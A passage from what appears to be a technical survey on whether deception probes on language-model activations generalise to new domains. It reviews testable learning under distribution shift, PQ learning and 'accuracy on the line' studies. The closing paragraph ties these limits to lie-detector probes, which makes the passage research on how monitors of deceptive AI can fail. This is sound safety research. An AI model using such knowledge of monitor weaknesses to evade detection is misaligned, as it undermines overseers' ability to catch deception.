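Instead of declining to answer on single items, a method can decline to certify a whole domain. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled examples from the old domain and unlabelled ones from the new domain. It either rejects the new domain or returns a classifier for it. The learner has to satisfy two conditions:

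- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if it returns a classifier, the classifier's error in the new domain is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs in the two domains have the same distribution, it returns a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

The new domain's inputs can have any distribution, because the learner can always reject an input instead of labelling it. In the simplest setting, one classifier in the class labels both domains without errors.

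One of their methods is based on where the plausible classifiers disagree. Suppose scores in the old domain are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every item above some unknown cut is positive. The labelled examples place the cut between 0.49 and 0.51. In the new domain, all scores are between 0.8 and 1. The divergence bound is useless here, because Δ/2 is 0.8. But every cut that fits the old data labels every new item positive, so the learner can accept and its classifier makes no errors. If a tenth of the new items had scores between 0.49 and 0.51, the learner would have to reject for any ε well below 0.1.

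The disagreement method is better than the divergence bound because it ignores classifiers that the old data have already ruled out. It runs efficiently for linear classifiers without a constant term when the old inputs have a suitably regular distribution. If the classifier has a constant term, as the probe does, the number of samples the disagreement method alone needs can grow exponentially with the number of input features.

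Klivans and colleagues therefore combine it with a second method, which averages products of up to k inputs in each domain and rejects if any average differs too much between the two. With 4,096 activations as inputs, pairs alone give about 8.4 million averages. For linear classifiers with a constant term and normally distributed inputs, the combined running time is the number of inputs raised to a power proportional to ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, and a power of 3 would mean about 69 billion steps for 4,096 inputs. If no classifier is perfect on both domains, the power in their general result grows roughly with 1/ε², which is 400 at the same ε.

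When the classifiers are imperfect, the guarantee also depends on the joint error λ. Soundness then means only that an accepted detector's error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a dependence of this kind. As with the divergence bound, an accepted detector can therefore be wrong about most items in the new domain if the labels there follow a different rule.

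Completeness is a weak guarantee for detector builders because it requires acceptance only when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, and the output of a new generator almost never does. A learner that rejected every new generator would still meet both conditions. A related model, PQ learning, returns a classifier together with a region in which to trust it, so the detector can abstain on unfamiliar items and answer on the rest. PQ learning is computationally at least as hard, because Klivans and colleagues show that any method for PQ learning also yields one for their model.

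### Accuracy in the old domain as a guide

Some developers choose the detector that scores best on familiar data and expect it to be the best elsewhere too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found considerable support for this in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on new examples from its training domain with its accuracy in a different domain. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes that stretch both ends of the scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

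Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later imitation of that dataset, a line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the new data explained 99.7 percent of the variation. A similar line explained 98.4 percent among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved the model along the line but not off it. Such lines predict accuracy on new data much more precisely than the divergence bounds do.

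Accuracy could still be far lower in the new domain than in the old one, because the line need not be the diagonal. Finding the line requires testing several models on labelled data from the new domain, and developers who have such data can test their own detector directly. For an unseen domain, developers have no such data and can only hope that the line slopes upwards.

Accuracy on familiar domains doesn't always predict accuracy on a new one. Miller and colleagues report an exception for tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs per model did not remove the variation.

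Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better in the training domain did worse in a new one. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this because of the models they compared. In the usual version of ColoredMNIST, for example, a classifier that relies on colour is 85 percent accurate in the training domains but 10 percent accurate in the test domain, while one that relies on shape is 75 percent accurate in both. A developer who compared only classifiers that rely on colour to about the same degree would not notice the trade-off.

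*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies wrong labels in the training data as one cause of accuracy moving in opposite directions in two domains. Its experiments used handwritten digits and satellite images with a spurious cue. With few wrong labels, accuracy in the two domains rose together, but with many, it rose in one and fell in the other. On the satellite images, the opposite movement occurred only when the models fitted the wrong labels completely, and stopping training early made the two accuracies rise together again.

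Deception datasets have both spurious cues and doubtful labels, so probe developers have particular reason not to assume that a probe that scores higher on familiar data will also score higher on unseen domains. A developer who chose among Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors by their scores on familiar lies would often have picked one that was slightly worse on other kinds of lies.
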